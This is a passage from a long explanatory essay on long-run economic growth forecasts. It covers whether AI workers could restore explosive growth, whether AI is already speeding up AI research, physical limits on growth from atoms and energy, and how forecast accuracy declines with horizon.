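A rival explanation is that growth stopped accelerating because useful ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. If so, a new supply of workers might not restart the acceleration. Davidson investigated this explanation and thinks it is probably wrong. In the models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating despite harder research if population had kept responding to output. Without that response, growth would have stopped accelerating even if research had been easier. He still considers it reasonable to be unsure.

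### When population will peak

The same theory predicts slower growth if nothing replaces the missing step. When ideas get harder to find, steady progress requires more and more researchers, and their number can't grow for long in a population that has stopped growing. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that growing numbers of people explain the steady growth of recent times, so he expects growth to slow this century unless AI prevents it.

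Forecasters disagree by more than fifty years about when population will peak. Yakovenko, who expects the peak around 2030, thinks the 1960 curve applied only from 1693, when his fitted curves switch to growth about four times as fast. He attributes the change to fossil fuels. To prevent the curve from reaching infinity, he altered the formula:

population = 263 billion ÷ √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Well before 2030, the 32 makes little difference and growth looks hyperbolic. In 2030 the first term is zero, so population peaks at 263 ÷ 32, or about 8.2 billion. Because the formula squares the number of years from 2030, population falls after the peak as fast as it rose before it. By 2062 it would be back to the formula's 1998 value of 5.8 billion, almost 30% below the peak.

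The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* projects a much later and higher peak, of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s, followed by a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance that population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. A more recent estimate by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick falls in between, with a peak near 9 billion by 2056, according to the Russian website APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*.

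The 2030 date already looks wrong. Population has passed Yakovenko's maximum, although he fitted World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's. His formula also has no terms for births or deaths. He argues that growth can't change society much faster than a human lifetime, but that doesn't explain why population should fall as steeply as it rose. His formula fits the recent slowdown better than the 1960 formula did, but he is still relying on the shape of a curve when he needs an account of how many children people will have.

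None of these forecasts has population rising in step with output, so on all of them Kremer's loop stays broken.

### Machines as workers

Davidson argues that AI could repair this feedback loop. If machines could do any job a person can, at lower cost, the economy could turn output into workers by building more machines. The loop would then run from ideas to output to AI workers and back to ideas. He also mentions other technologies that might have the same effect, such as artificial wombs and detailed computer simulations of human brains.

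His argument relies on increasing returns. If every factory in the world were copied together with its workers, output would double without any new inventions, because the new factories could use the designs of the old ones. If technology also became twice as productive, output would quadruple, although every input had only doubled. Today's economy can't do this because it can't manufacture workers. If it kept producing more laptops, it would eventually run out of people to use them.

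A toy model that Davidson uses shows what difference this makes. Output is K^α, where K stands for everything the economy can produce more of, and the economy reinvests a fixed share of its output in K. If α is below 1, doubling K less than doubles output. If α is above 1, there are increasing returns. The model gives the growth equation from the section on fitting curves, with B equal to 1 − 1/α, so the effect of each α on growth is easy to calculate:

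| α | B | Growth after output doubles, starting from 3% | Years from 3% growth to 30% | Years from 10% growth to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1.5 | 1.1% | never | never |
| 1 | 0 | 3% | never | never |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 3.4% | 180 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 3.8% | 90 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.2% | 60 | 13 |

The values of α are illustrative. The first row resembles an economy that can add machines but not workers and has no new technology. The second resembles one that can add both, still without new technology. The remaining rows add increasingly strong technological progress.

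Davidson's report is about explosive growth, for which the threshold is 30% a year. In this model, restoring the loop brings explosive growth this century only if returns increase strongly. An economy that started at 3% growth would reach 30% in about 2086 with an α of 2, but not until about 2116 with an α of 1.5. To reach it much sooner, AI would have to both restore the loop and raise growth substantially at the start, perhaps because AI workers were cheap and quick to build.

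Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He got this by multiplying a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently capable AI would arrive in time by a chance of more than a third that it would then cause explosive growth. Experts in a survey he cites were much more sceptical. Each was 90% confident that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the survey gave them growth rates only from 1900 onwards and included no questions about AI.

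### Objections from economics

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, objects that such models are very sensitive to the exact value of α. If α is slightly below 1, growth eventually fades, and if it is slightly above 1, output goes to infinity. Nobody can measure α precisely enough to know which side of 1 the economy would be on, so he thinks the predicted explosion follows almost automatically from an assumption.

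This is a good reason not to believe in infinite output, but it matters less for the coming century. Starting from 3%, growth after 100 years would be about 2.6% with an α of 0.95 and 3.5% with an α of 1.05. Values of α close to 1 therefore lead to similar growth over the century, and explosive growth this century requires a value well above 1.

Davidson also turns the objection against steady exponential growth, which in most models requires α, or some similar number, to have exactly the right value. Growth can speed up or slow down over a wide range of values. He concludes that the steady growth of the past century may be a temporary phase. He allows for an exception, a model by the economist Pietro Peretto in which growth stays steady without any special number because new firms keep appearing and spread research more thinly. But that model also implies that output would become infinite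 if governments banned new firms.

Hammond's second objection is that ideas are getting harder to find. He quotes a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Davidson replies that his models already include this. The number of human researchers can't double every 13 years indefinitely, but the number of AI researchers might double much faster, because the economy could build more of them as it grew.

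It is less clear whether AI workers would be as useful as the human researchers they joined. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who defend the possibility of explosive growth, found that ordinary inputs could have an α as low as 0.68 if Bloom's estimate of the return to research held. FAI's essay suggests that this return would fall towards zero if AI workers became extremely plentiful. No data can settle the question, because research effort has never grown a thousandfold in a few years. Hammond still expects AI to speed up growth considerably for a time, but finds it hard to imagine growth staying at 30%.

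### Tasks that machines can't do

Another objection is that a few tasks could hold back the rest of the economy. Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in 2017 that essential tasks that are hard to improve can limit growth, however good machines become at everything else. People might also choose to have humans keep doing some of these tasks. Hammond points out that people in Washington pay baristas over $17 an hour to pour coffee, which machines can already do.

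Suppose producing anything takes ten tasks in fixed proportions, each using a tenth of the world's working hours, and machines learn to do nine of them at almost no cost. Everyone could move to the tenth task, and output would rise tenfold and then stop. A single remaining bottleneck would therefore prevent unlimited growth, but not necessarily a period of explosive growth. If the tenfold rise took nine years, growth would average about 29% a year.

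Davidson accepts that a bottleneck might prevent explosive growth, but he puts the chance of this at less than 50%, because removing it would bring huge rewards and one country's success might be enough. He also notes that China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018. But that growth came largely from adopting methods that already existed elsewhere, and an economy at the technological frontier would have to invent its own.

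In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish three stages: inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and making the changes that people and organisations need before they benefit. The last stage is usually the slowest. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. If AI spreads in the same way, better models will not quickly produce a much larger economy.

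Business data so far support them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

Slow adoption is less of an obstacle inside the companies that develop AI, because they can use a new model the day they finish it and have strong reasons to. If AI sped up its own improvement there, far more capable systems could arrive before the rest of the economy had adapted to the present ones. Those systems might also do some of the adapting, for instance by redesigning a firm's procedures. The pace of AI research is therefore an important part of the disagreement.

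### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress in AI could keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Using AI for research isn't enough to cause one, because each improvement also has to lead to a further improvement that is at least as large. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

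return to research × extra research per point of capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The first number is about 1, because AI companies' research inputs and the efficiency of their algorithms have both roughly tripled every year. This means that each year they need about a third as much computing power to reach the same level of performance. The third number is about 6.5. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, a model gains about 6.5 points whenever algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7.

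The condition therefore holds if one extra point of capability raises research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. For comparison, two successive models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, were one point apart.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent and studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. One well-known trial found that it slowed experienced programmers down. By 2026 the company's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, and its models had gained 16 points. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the 15% threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold rise.

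At 9%, AI still adds a good deal to progress. If researchers made algorithms 10% more efficient, the resulting better models would help produce a further gain of about 6%, which would lead to another of 3%, then 2%, and so on. The total would be about 23%, more than twice the original improvement, but the gains would shrink towards zero unless people kept making improvements of their own.

The conclusion is sensitive to figures that nobody knows well. The table varies one assumption at a time. The tenfold estimate of algorithmic progress comes from a published study that the paper cites, and the alternative values in the other rows are illustrative.

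| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point | Self-sustaining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 15% | 9% | no |
| Staff are twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% | no |
| Research inputs grow fivefold a year, not threefold | 23% | 9% | no |
| The fourfold gain came entirely from the last 8 points | 15% | 19% | yes |
| Algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three | 7% | 9% | yes |

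The fourth row matters because the benefit of each point has probably been rising. An early chatbot was still useless for research after improving by a point, but a similar improvement in a capable coding agent might save weeks of work. The current figure could therefore be much higher than the average since February 2025.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. It comes from people judging their own productivity, and a survey by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times among technical workers more generally. Coding is also only part of research. An engineer who writes programs four times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

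Other evidence suggests that AI is becoming more useful, but doesn't measure the change precisely. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. In a comparison of research decisions, its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Companies don't usually devote scarce resources to something they think is useless, but the increase is better evidence that OpenAI expected AI to help than that it did.

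These figures suggest that AI had started to speed up AI research by 2026, but probably not yet by enough to sustain an acceleration on its own. The figures are too uncertain to rule out that the speedup was already large enough.

### From faster research to a larger economy

An acceleration could begin and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that use computing power, only one of which AI can improve. If each accounts for half the cost, even cutting the cost of that one to zero would only double the efficiency of the whole. They expect such limits to cause spurts of growth. Progress might also stall for lack of good data, or of computing power for experiments. Some algorithmic improvements help only in very large models, so companies might gain little from them without building more data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US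 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

AI might also get much better at improving AI without getting much better at most other work. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct, so AI systems can practise such tasks many times. Feedback on running a hospital is slower and less clear. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration in easily checked tasks is more likely in the near term than one across most of the economy. Davidson's loop requires the broader acceleration, because machines have to replace workers in general.

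On the other hand, success in a narrow field could pay for progress in others. Revenue from AI has roughly tripled each year, and companies can spend it on more computing power and data, though outside investors still provide much of the money. A narrow system might also discover how models can learn new jobs from far fewer examples, which would extend progress to many other fields.

AI passes the test for bringing a technology back into a trend argument, because the chance of explosive growth this century depends heavily on whether machines can replace human workers. Davidson puts that chance at more than a third if such machines arrive in time, and he expects growth to slow if they don't. If the chance without them is assumed to be 1%, then a 30% chance that they arrive makes the overall chance of explosive growth about 11%, and an 80% chance makes it about 27%. Past growth shows that the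 world economy can speed up enormously, and Kremer's loop gives a plausible reason why it did. But extra output no longer leads to more people, so anyone who predicts another acceleration this century is also making a prediction about AI, or about some other invention that could take its place.

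## How long growth can continue before physical limits

Physics limits how long growth can last, whether it speeds up, slows down or continues at today's rate. A forecaster can calculate such a limit without knowing what drives growth. They pick something that exists in a fixed amount, such as atoms or sunlight, and work out when a growing economy would need more than there is.

### Atoms

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky starts from growth of 2% a year, his estimate for countries that already use the best available technology. After 8,200 years at that rate, output would have doubled 234 times, to about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size.

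He then divides a high estimate of the galaxy's mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, which gives about 5 × 10⁶⁹ atoms. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy. Nobody could fetch atoms from other galaxies within 8,200 years, because nothing travels faster than light and our own galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across.

Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, made the argument earlier with a faster growth rate. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes his calculation, in which the world economy doubles every 15 years and grows by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years. He started from a round figure of ten billion people, so the final economy would match the output of 10²¹⁰ people at today's living standard, or 10¹⁴⁰ people for every atom in the galaxy.

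Errors in the atom count make little difference to how long growth could continue. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) use a lower estimate of the galaxy's mass and put only about 6.5% of it in ordinary matter, which gives roughly 10⁶⁸ atoms. Karnofsky's estimate is almost fifty times higher, but with the smaller number, an economy growing at 2% would reach one present-day world economy per atom only about 200 years sooner. With Earth's atoms alone, about 10⁵⁰, it would take 5,800 years.

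The growth rate makes much more difference:

| Growth rate | Years until output is 10⁷⁰ times today's |
|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 161,000 |
| 1% a year | 16,200 |
| 2% a year | 8,100 |
| 3% a year | 5,500 |
| 30% a year (explosive growth) | 610 |
| 100% a year | 230 |
| Doubling every month | 19 |

### Energy

Energy gives a much earlier limit. The physicist Tom Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), puts the world's energy use at 18 terawatts (trillion watts) and notes that it has typically grown by 2–3% a year. He uses 2.3%, which makes the arithmetic easy because it multiplies energy use by ten every century. The calculation goes like this:

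1. At the top of the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,360 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun. Over the whole disc of the Earth, that comes to about 173,000 terawatts.
2. This is about 9,600 times present energy use, or almost four factors of ten. Energy use would reach it in about 400 years.
3. The Sun's whole output, in all directions, is about 2 × 10¹³ times present energy use. That is a little over 13 factors of ten, so energy use would reach it in about 1,300 years.
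4. The galaxy has about 100 billion stars, which adds 11 more factors of ten and 1,100 more years. But this last step is impossible, because light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

The starting figure, like the number of atoms, has little effect on the result. If present energy use were 14 terawatts, Murphy's figure for the year 2000, each date would be only 11 years later.

Fusion or some other source could supply energy beyond the sunlight that reaches Earth, but it would create a heat problem. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, so the temperature rises until the outgoing heat matches the incoming heat. Murphy's formula for the average surface temperature, in kelvin, is roughly:

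temperature = ((962 + p) ÷ (4 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸))^¼ + 33

The 962 is the sunlight that Earth absorbs, in watts per square metre of its disc, and p is the heat from human energy use in the same units. The 33 allows for the greenhouse effect. In 2000, p was only about 0.1, so waste heat had almost no effect on the climate. With tenfold growth each century, the formula gives:

| Year | Energy use compared with 2000 | Warming from waste heat |
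|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 10 times | 0.07°C |
| 2200 | 100 times | 0.7°C |
| 2300 | 1,000 times | 7°C |
| 2400 | 10,000 times | 54°C |

Earth's average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water around 2430. People could avoid this by moving heavy energy use into space, but after 1,300 years of such growth, meeting demand would require a source more powerful than the Sun.

Murphy presents the calculation to show that blind extrapolation leads to absurd results, which he doesn't expect to happen. He also points out that energy growth has been slowing for about 50 years, and that it depended on a growing population and fossil fuels, neither of which can keep expanding for centuries.

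### The speed of light

A civilisation that spreads into space can keep gaining resources for much longer, but not exponentially. Sandberg and Manheim point out that after t years of expansion it can't have gone further than light travels in t years. Everything it can use lies inside a sphere with that radius, and the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. If matter is spread evenly, the most it can have is

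resources = k × t³

where k is a constant. Resources then increase by 3 × k × t² a year. Dividing this by the total gives a growth rate of 3/t.

The limit is therefore 3% a year after 100 years of expansion, 0.3% after 1,000, 0.03% after 10,000 and 0.0003% after a million. A civilisation that started slowly could grow faster than this for a while as it caught up with the maximum, but it couldn't keep doing so. Between year 1,000 and year 10,000, the maximum rises by a factor of 1,000, while growth of 2% a year would require a factor of about 10⁷⁷.

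Matter is unevenly distributed, so growth would be less smooth than the formula implies. Sandberg and Manheim estimate that reaching the far side of the galaxy would take at least 60,000 years. After the small galaxies nearby, there is a gap of about a million light-years before Andromeda, the next large galaxy.

### How growth might end

These limits mean that present growth rates can last for only a brief part of a long future. Suppose that output can never exceed 10⁷⁰ times today's level and that civilisation lasts another million years. Growth could then average at most 0.016% a year. At 2% a year, the economy would reach the limit in less than 1% of that time.

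Karnofsky concludes that this century will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing in history. But he notes that many more centuries could have 2% growth if output repeatedly collapsed and recovered, because each collapse would undo some of the growth before it. Bostrom considers an endless cycle of this kind among his possible futures.

It is much harder to say how growth will end. Karnofsky describes three possibilities: growth fades and output levels off, growth speeds up enormously until it reaches physical limits, or a catastrophe destroys much of the economy. All three are compatible with the calculations above. A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity, which output can't do, but Karnofsky suggests reading it as a forecast that output will grow as fast as possible until limits stop it.

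The calculations give the latest date by which growth at a certain rate must have stopped, not a likely date. Growth could stop thousands of years earlier for some other reason. Murphy thinks energy use could peak within decades and then decline. He cites *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that modeled population, industry and resources by computer and projected collapse before 2100 under most assumptions. In those models, damage from pollution and depletion appears decades after its causes, so growth continues for too long.

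Murphy says the report explored how such systems tend to behave and did not make explicit predictions. A collapse this century may be possible, but the argument for one depends on how quickly people notice the damage and find substitutes for scarce materials, and calculating how many atoms or how much sunlight is available doesn't help estimate either.

### Can value grow without more matter?

The main objection is that economic output measures value, not weight or energy. A better novel, for example, can be worth more without using more paper. Malani's *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* describes a long-standing debate, often between natural scientists, who emphasise finite resources, and economists, who emphasise better productivity and substitution. Smith's *How long can we sustain economic growth?* (2024) takes the economists' side and argues that growth often means using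 fewer resources than before.

In reply to Hanson, the economist Bryan Caplan gave the extreme example at Econlib (2009) of a universe with one person and one very good virtual reality machine, inside which that person is a god. It isn't obvious that the number of atoms in the machine limits how good such a life could be.

Sandberg and Manheim, who think growth must slow down, give a calculation that strengthens the objection. They estimate that the galaxy could in principle store 10¹³⁴ bits of information, so it could be in 2 to the power of 10¹³⁴ different states. Annual growth of 2% for 100,000 years multiplies output by only 10⁸⁶⁰. There will always be arrangements of matter that nobody has tried, and if people kept finding better ones, output could grow for a very long time with no extra matter or energy.

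Some growth without extra energy is already happening. According to Murphy, the energy used per dollar of world output has fallen by about 1.1% a year. But part of that fall comes from more efficient machines, which are approaching their limits. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. At 1% a year, a threefold improvement would take 110 years. After that, growth without extra energy would have to come from what *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) calls "everything else", such as services and innovation.

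Murphy argues that this can't continue for long either. If physical production stopped growing when it made up half the economy, while total output still rose tenfold each century, physical goods would be 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food, energy and materials would become almost free, although everyone needs them and their supply is fixed. Murphy thinks this is absurd, because one person could then buy them all and raise the price. He expects their share of spending to stop falling eventually, and growth to stop with it. If the share never fell below 25%, for example, the economy could only double, which would take about 30 years.

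This is the weakest part of his case. Everyone needs air, and its supply is fixed, but it is free because there is more than enough for everyone. Growth could also continue if energy never became cheap. Suppose people always spend 10% of their income on energy, the supply never changes, and better designs double the value of everything they make with it. Output and the price of energy relative to other goods both double, so energy's share of spending stays at 10%. The maximum output therefore depends on how much designs can improve, not on whether physical goods keep a minimum share of spending.

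### How much value can one atom hold?

Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, addresses that question directly. He imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. A year made up of such seconds would be worth about 3 × 10⁷ times present world output. He then imagines that every atom in the galaxy is a person having a year like that. At 2% growth, the economy would reach this level in about 9,000 years. After another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be about 20 billion times better still. (Karnofsky's own figure for the perfect year is ten times higher because he overstates the number of seconds in a year, but 2% growth makes up a factor of ten in only 116 years.)

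He admits that this doesn't prove 2% growth can't last that long. Someone might discover an experience that people value at 10⁷¹ times today's world output. But a person who valued it that highly, and was indifferent to risk, would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of having it. Real people aren't indifferent to risk, so they might refuse the bet even if they valued the experience that highly, but the example shows how far such an experience would have to be from anything people value now.

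Sandberg and Manheim extend the test to 100,000 years. They imagine converting the whole mass of the galaxy into people immediately, which would give about 4 × 10⁴⁰ of them, and ignore their need for food and air. They add up everything these people would produce and compare it with the present value of humanity's current income. Even absurdly productive people give a low rate of return:

| Value each person produces per year | Average annual return over 100,000 years |
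|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.08% |
| $100 trillion, about the whole world's output in 2020 | 0.1% |
| $10¹⁰⁰ | 0.3% |

For output to grow at 2% throughout, each of them would have to be producing about $10⁸³³ a year by the end.

The remaining disagreement is about where the limit lies. No known law of physics sets a maximum value per atom, so someone who agrees with Caplan can always suppose that better experiences are possible. Sandberg and Manheim reply that anyone who values things is also a physical being and can't place infinite value on anything. That gives a finite limit, but they accept that it is far larger than their limit on economic growth, so it might not stop growth within ten thousand years. The case against 2% growth for that long therefore depends on how strange the result would be, and on the fact that the only reason to expect it is a trend that is only a few centuries old.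 These considerations make such growth very unlikely but don't rule it out.

The dispute also matters over shorter periods. By the year 3000, growth of 2% a year would multiply output by about 240 million. The sunlight that strikes Earth would let people increase energy use about 10,000-fold, so if they used no more than that, they would have to get about 25,000 times as much value from each unit of energy as they do now. Reaching that level of output therefore requires either large-scale expansion into space or value that grows much faster than energy use. The world of 3000 could still be far richer without either, since output could rise a hundredfold and then stop without coming near these limits.

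## How reliability changes with distance

Physical limits allow very different forecasts for the year 3000, from a world a little richer than today's to one a hundred times richer. As the horizon gets longer, forecasts of the level of output quickly become less reliable, but forecasts of whether it will rise or fall become slightly more reliable under some conditions.

### Two sources of error

Suppose output grows by an average of μ a year, and a random shock pushes each year's growth above or below that average. The shocks are independent and have a standard deviation, or typical size, of σ. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. They apply it to the logarithm of output, because then the growth over several years is the sum of the growth in each year.

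A forecaster estimates μ from the last m years and assumes that growth will continue at that rate for τ years. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

1. Shocks accumulate. The variance of a shock is the square of its typical size, σ². Variances of independent shocks add up, so after τ years they come to σ²τ.
2. The estimated growth rate is slightly wrong. An average of m noisy years has a variance of σ²/m. The forecast repeats the same mistake in each of the τ years, which multiplies the mistake by τ and its variance by τ², giving σ²τ²/m.

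Together these give

variance of the forecast error = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

and the typical error is the square root of that. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derive the formula and add a correction for the fact that forecasters have to estimate σ too. The correction doubles the variance if m is 5 but adds only 2% if m is 100.

Future shocks and the mistake in the estimated growth rate contribute equally to the forecast's error variance when the horizon is as long as the record. Beyond that point, the growth-rate mistake contributes more. In a forecast 1,000 years ahead based on 100 years of data, it accounts for about 91% of the variance, and future shocks account for the other 9%.

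The table uses invented but plausible values: growth of 3% a year, shocks of 2% and 100 years of data. It ignores physical limits.

| Years ahead | Output, as a multiple of today's | 95% range | Expected growth divided by typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.2 to 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 3.2 to 6.3 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 20 | 12 to 35 | 10.6 |
| 1,000 | 11 trillion | 0.17 trillion to 650 trillion | 14.3 |

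At 50 years, the top of the forecast range for output is about twice the bottom. At 1,000 years, it is about 3,700 times the bottom, so the forecast is of very little use for estimating output that far ahead.

The last column shows how safe the direction is. It measures how many typical errors would have to go the wrong way before output ended up below today's level. This number rises with the horizon, because at first expected growth increases faster than the error does. Over very long horizons both increase in proportion to τ, so the number approaches a ceiling of

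μ × √m ÷ σ

which is 15 here. The ceiling depends only on the past data. In the very long run, good and bad years cancel out, and the direction can be wrong only if the true average growth rate was negative all along and the forecaster happened to observe a lucky century.

With a ceiling of 15, that possibility is negligible. The effect is clearer with a weaker trend. If growth averages 0.3% a year with the same shocks, the ceiling is 1.5. The chance that output will be higher than today rises from 56% after one year to 81% after 50 years and 92% after 1,000, but it cannot exceed 93% without a longer record.

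### How well the formula works

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the costs of technologies such as transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals. They repeatedly chose a date in the past, estimated the trend from only the five yearly changes before it, and compared the forecast with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts this way, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as expected, once the researchers allowed for how an unusually good year tends to be followed by another.

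That allowance can matter a lot. Solar modules had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, with shocks of about 15%. The simple formula gives a chance of between 1% and 2% that they would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013, while Farmer and Lafond's corrected model gives about 5%.

They also found that trends do sometimes change suddenly, but not by enough or often enough to make forecasting useless. Their choice of technologies probably makes forecasting look a little more reliable than it is. They started with 66 and dropped the 13 without a statistically significant fall in cost, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They made that choice using the whole record, which forecasters would not have had at the time.

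The formula also assumes that the average growth rate never changes. Farmer and Lafond note that if it drifts, the variance can grow faster than τ². Confidence in the direction then eventually falls with distance. Suppose the underlying growth rate in the 3% example moves up or down at random by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The chance that output will be higher is then almost 100% after 50 years, about 95% after 1,000 years and about 70% after 10,000.

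Twenty years of forecasts can't rule out a drift this slow. A much longer record might, but for world output the longer record shows that the growth rate has changed enormously. A forecaster with 12,000 years of data therefore can't set m to 12,000, because economies grew differently for most of that time.

### When the trend ends

A growth rate can also change because the mechanism behind it changes. After such a regime change, the old trend no longer describes events, as when richer families stopped having more children. If regime changes have a constant hazard rate of h a year, the chance that the trend lasts τ years is (1 − h)^τ.

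The next table uses an illustrative hazard of 1 in 300. Its last column assumes that after a regime change, output is equally likely to end up above or below today's level.

| Years ahead | Chance that the old trend still holds | Chance that output is higher than today |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85% | 92% |
| 100 | 72% | 86% |
| 300 | 37% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 52% |

A regime change is therefore a much bigger threat to a thousand-year forecast than random shocks. The 52% is probably too pessimistic, since output would usually have risen before the change came. If growth then stopped, output would stay above today's level and the forecast would still have the direction right. But a claim that output will be higher in 3000 is mostly a claim about what will happen after the present trend ends.

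Nobody knows how likely the world economy is to change regime in a given year. Hanson's history of growth modes contains two changes in roughly 7,000 years, or one every 3,500 years. But the Industrial Revolution and the end of the feedback loop between output and population came only about a century apart, which suggests a yearly chance closer to 1 in 100.

If the two hazards are equally likely to be correct, a trend's chance of lasting 1,000 years is the average of its chances under each. The trend would almost certainly end within that time if the hazard is 1 in 100, but would have a 75% chance of lasting if it is 1 in 3,500, so the overall chance is about 38%. Averaging the hazards themselves gives about 1 in 194, which wrongly puts the chance below 1%. Uncertainty about the hazard makes very long survival much more likely than it would be under a single best guess.

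### When one outcome is permanent

History might have several absorbing states, so a forecaster making a claim about the final state needs to know which one will come first. Bostrom's traveller was easy to locate after five hours because she had only one destination.

Suppose there are two, A and B, and whichever comes first rules out the other. A might be human extinction and B a very stable world order that prevents it. If A has a hazard of 0.1% a year and B has a hazard of 0.3% (both invented), the combined hazard is 0.4%, and the chances develop like this:

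| Years ahead | Neither has happened | A has happened | B has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82% | 5% | 14% |
| 200 | 45% | 14% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 25% | 74% |
| 10,000 | almost 0% | 25% | 75% |

We can predict more confidently whether the world will still be undecided between A and B in 10,000 years than in 200. But the forecast of which one it will reach never becomes more certain than a 25 to 75 split.

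That split arises because in any year when one of them happens, the chance that it is A is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. This chance is the same every year, so it is also the chance that the final result is A. If both hazards were ten times smaller, the result would take ten times as long, but the split would be the same. If A's hazard alone doubled, A's share would rise to 40%.

This depends on the hazards staying high enough for one of the events to happen eventually. If both hazards halved every century, the chance of either event ever happening would be only about 44% (11% for A and 33% for B). The ratio between the hazards also has to stay fixed, because timing matters again if A is the greater danger in the next century and B becomes likelier afterwards.

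Past trends rarely reveal the ratio of the two hazards because neither event has happened yet. The chance of going n years without either is (1 − a − b)ⁿ, where a and b are the annual hazards of A and B, so it depends only on their sum. A thousand years without A or B is evidence that the sum is small, but for a given sum it is equally likely whether A is three times as probable as B or B is three times as probable as A. Steady growth during those years doesn't help either, since growth could continue normally until the day one of them occurs.

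Evidence about the ratio has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from near misses, if these have the same causes as the event itself, or from an understanding of how each event would happen. A trend can help if it affects only one of the hazards. For example, a steady rise in the number of people able to make a deadly virus is evidence about extinction in a way that a rise in total output is not.

### How forecasts over decades have turned out

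These calculations show how errors should behave if the models are right. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence of how accurate people's forecasts of ten years or more have actually been. His main conclusion was that it is hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score, and few gave probabilities. Even a precise forecast could be impossible to check, for instance because a government had stopped measuring the quantity. Most also had no simple baseline forecasts to compare them with, so he couldn't tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult.

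Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, argues that such forecasts are really medium-term, and says he knows of no dataset of forecasts that reach more than a century ahead. Studies of shorter horizons consistently find that accuracy declines with distance. Fye and colleagues (2013), whom he cites, concluded that long-term technology forecasts did worse than random guesses.

The speed of the decline is less clear. The psychologist Philip Tetlock wrote that the accuracy of experts in his earlier research "declined toward chance five years out". Tarsney points out that their accuracy was still significantly above chance at five years. An online discussion of Muehlhauser's review, *How feasible is long range forecasting*, highlights his footnote on unpublished data from Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments. The data are compatible with a fairly slow decline, but most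 questions in those tournaments were about events months away, so the slow decline may not continue over decades.

Tetlock has since tested forecasts of up to 25 years. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), he, Karvetski and colleagues analysed forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters estimated the probability that certain countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that national borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose things that change slowly and rarely to give long-range forecasting a fair chance.

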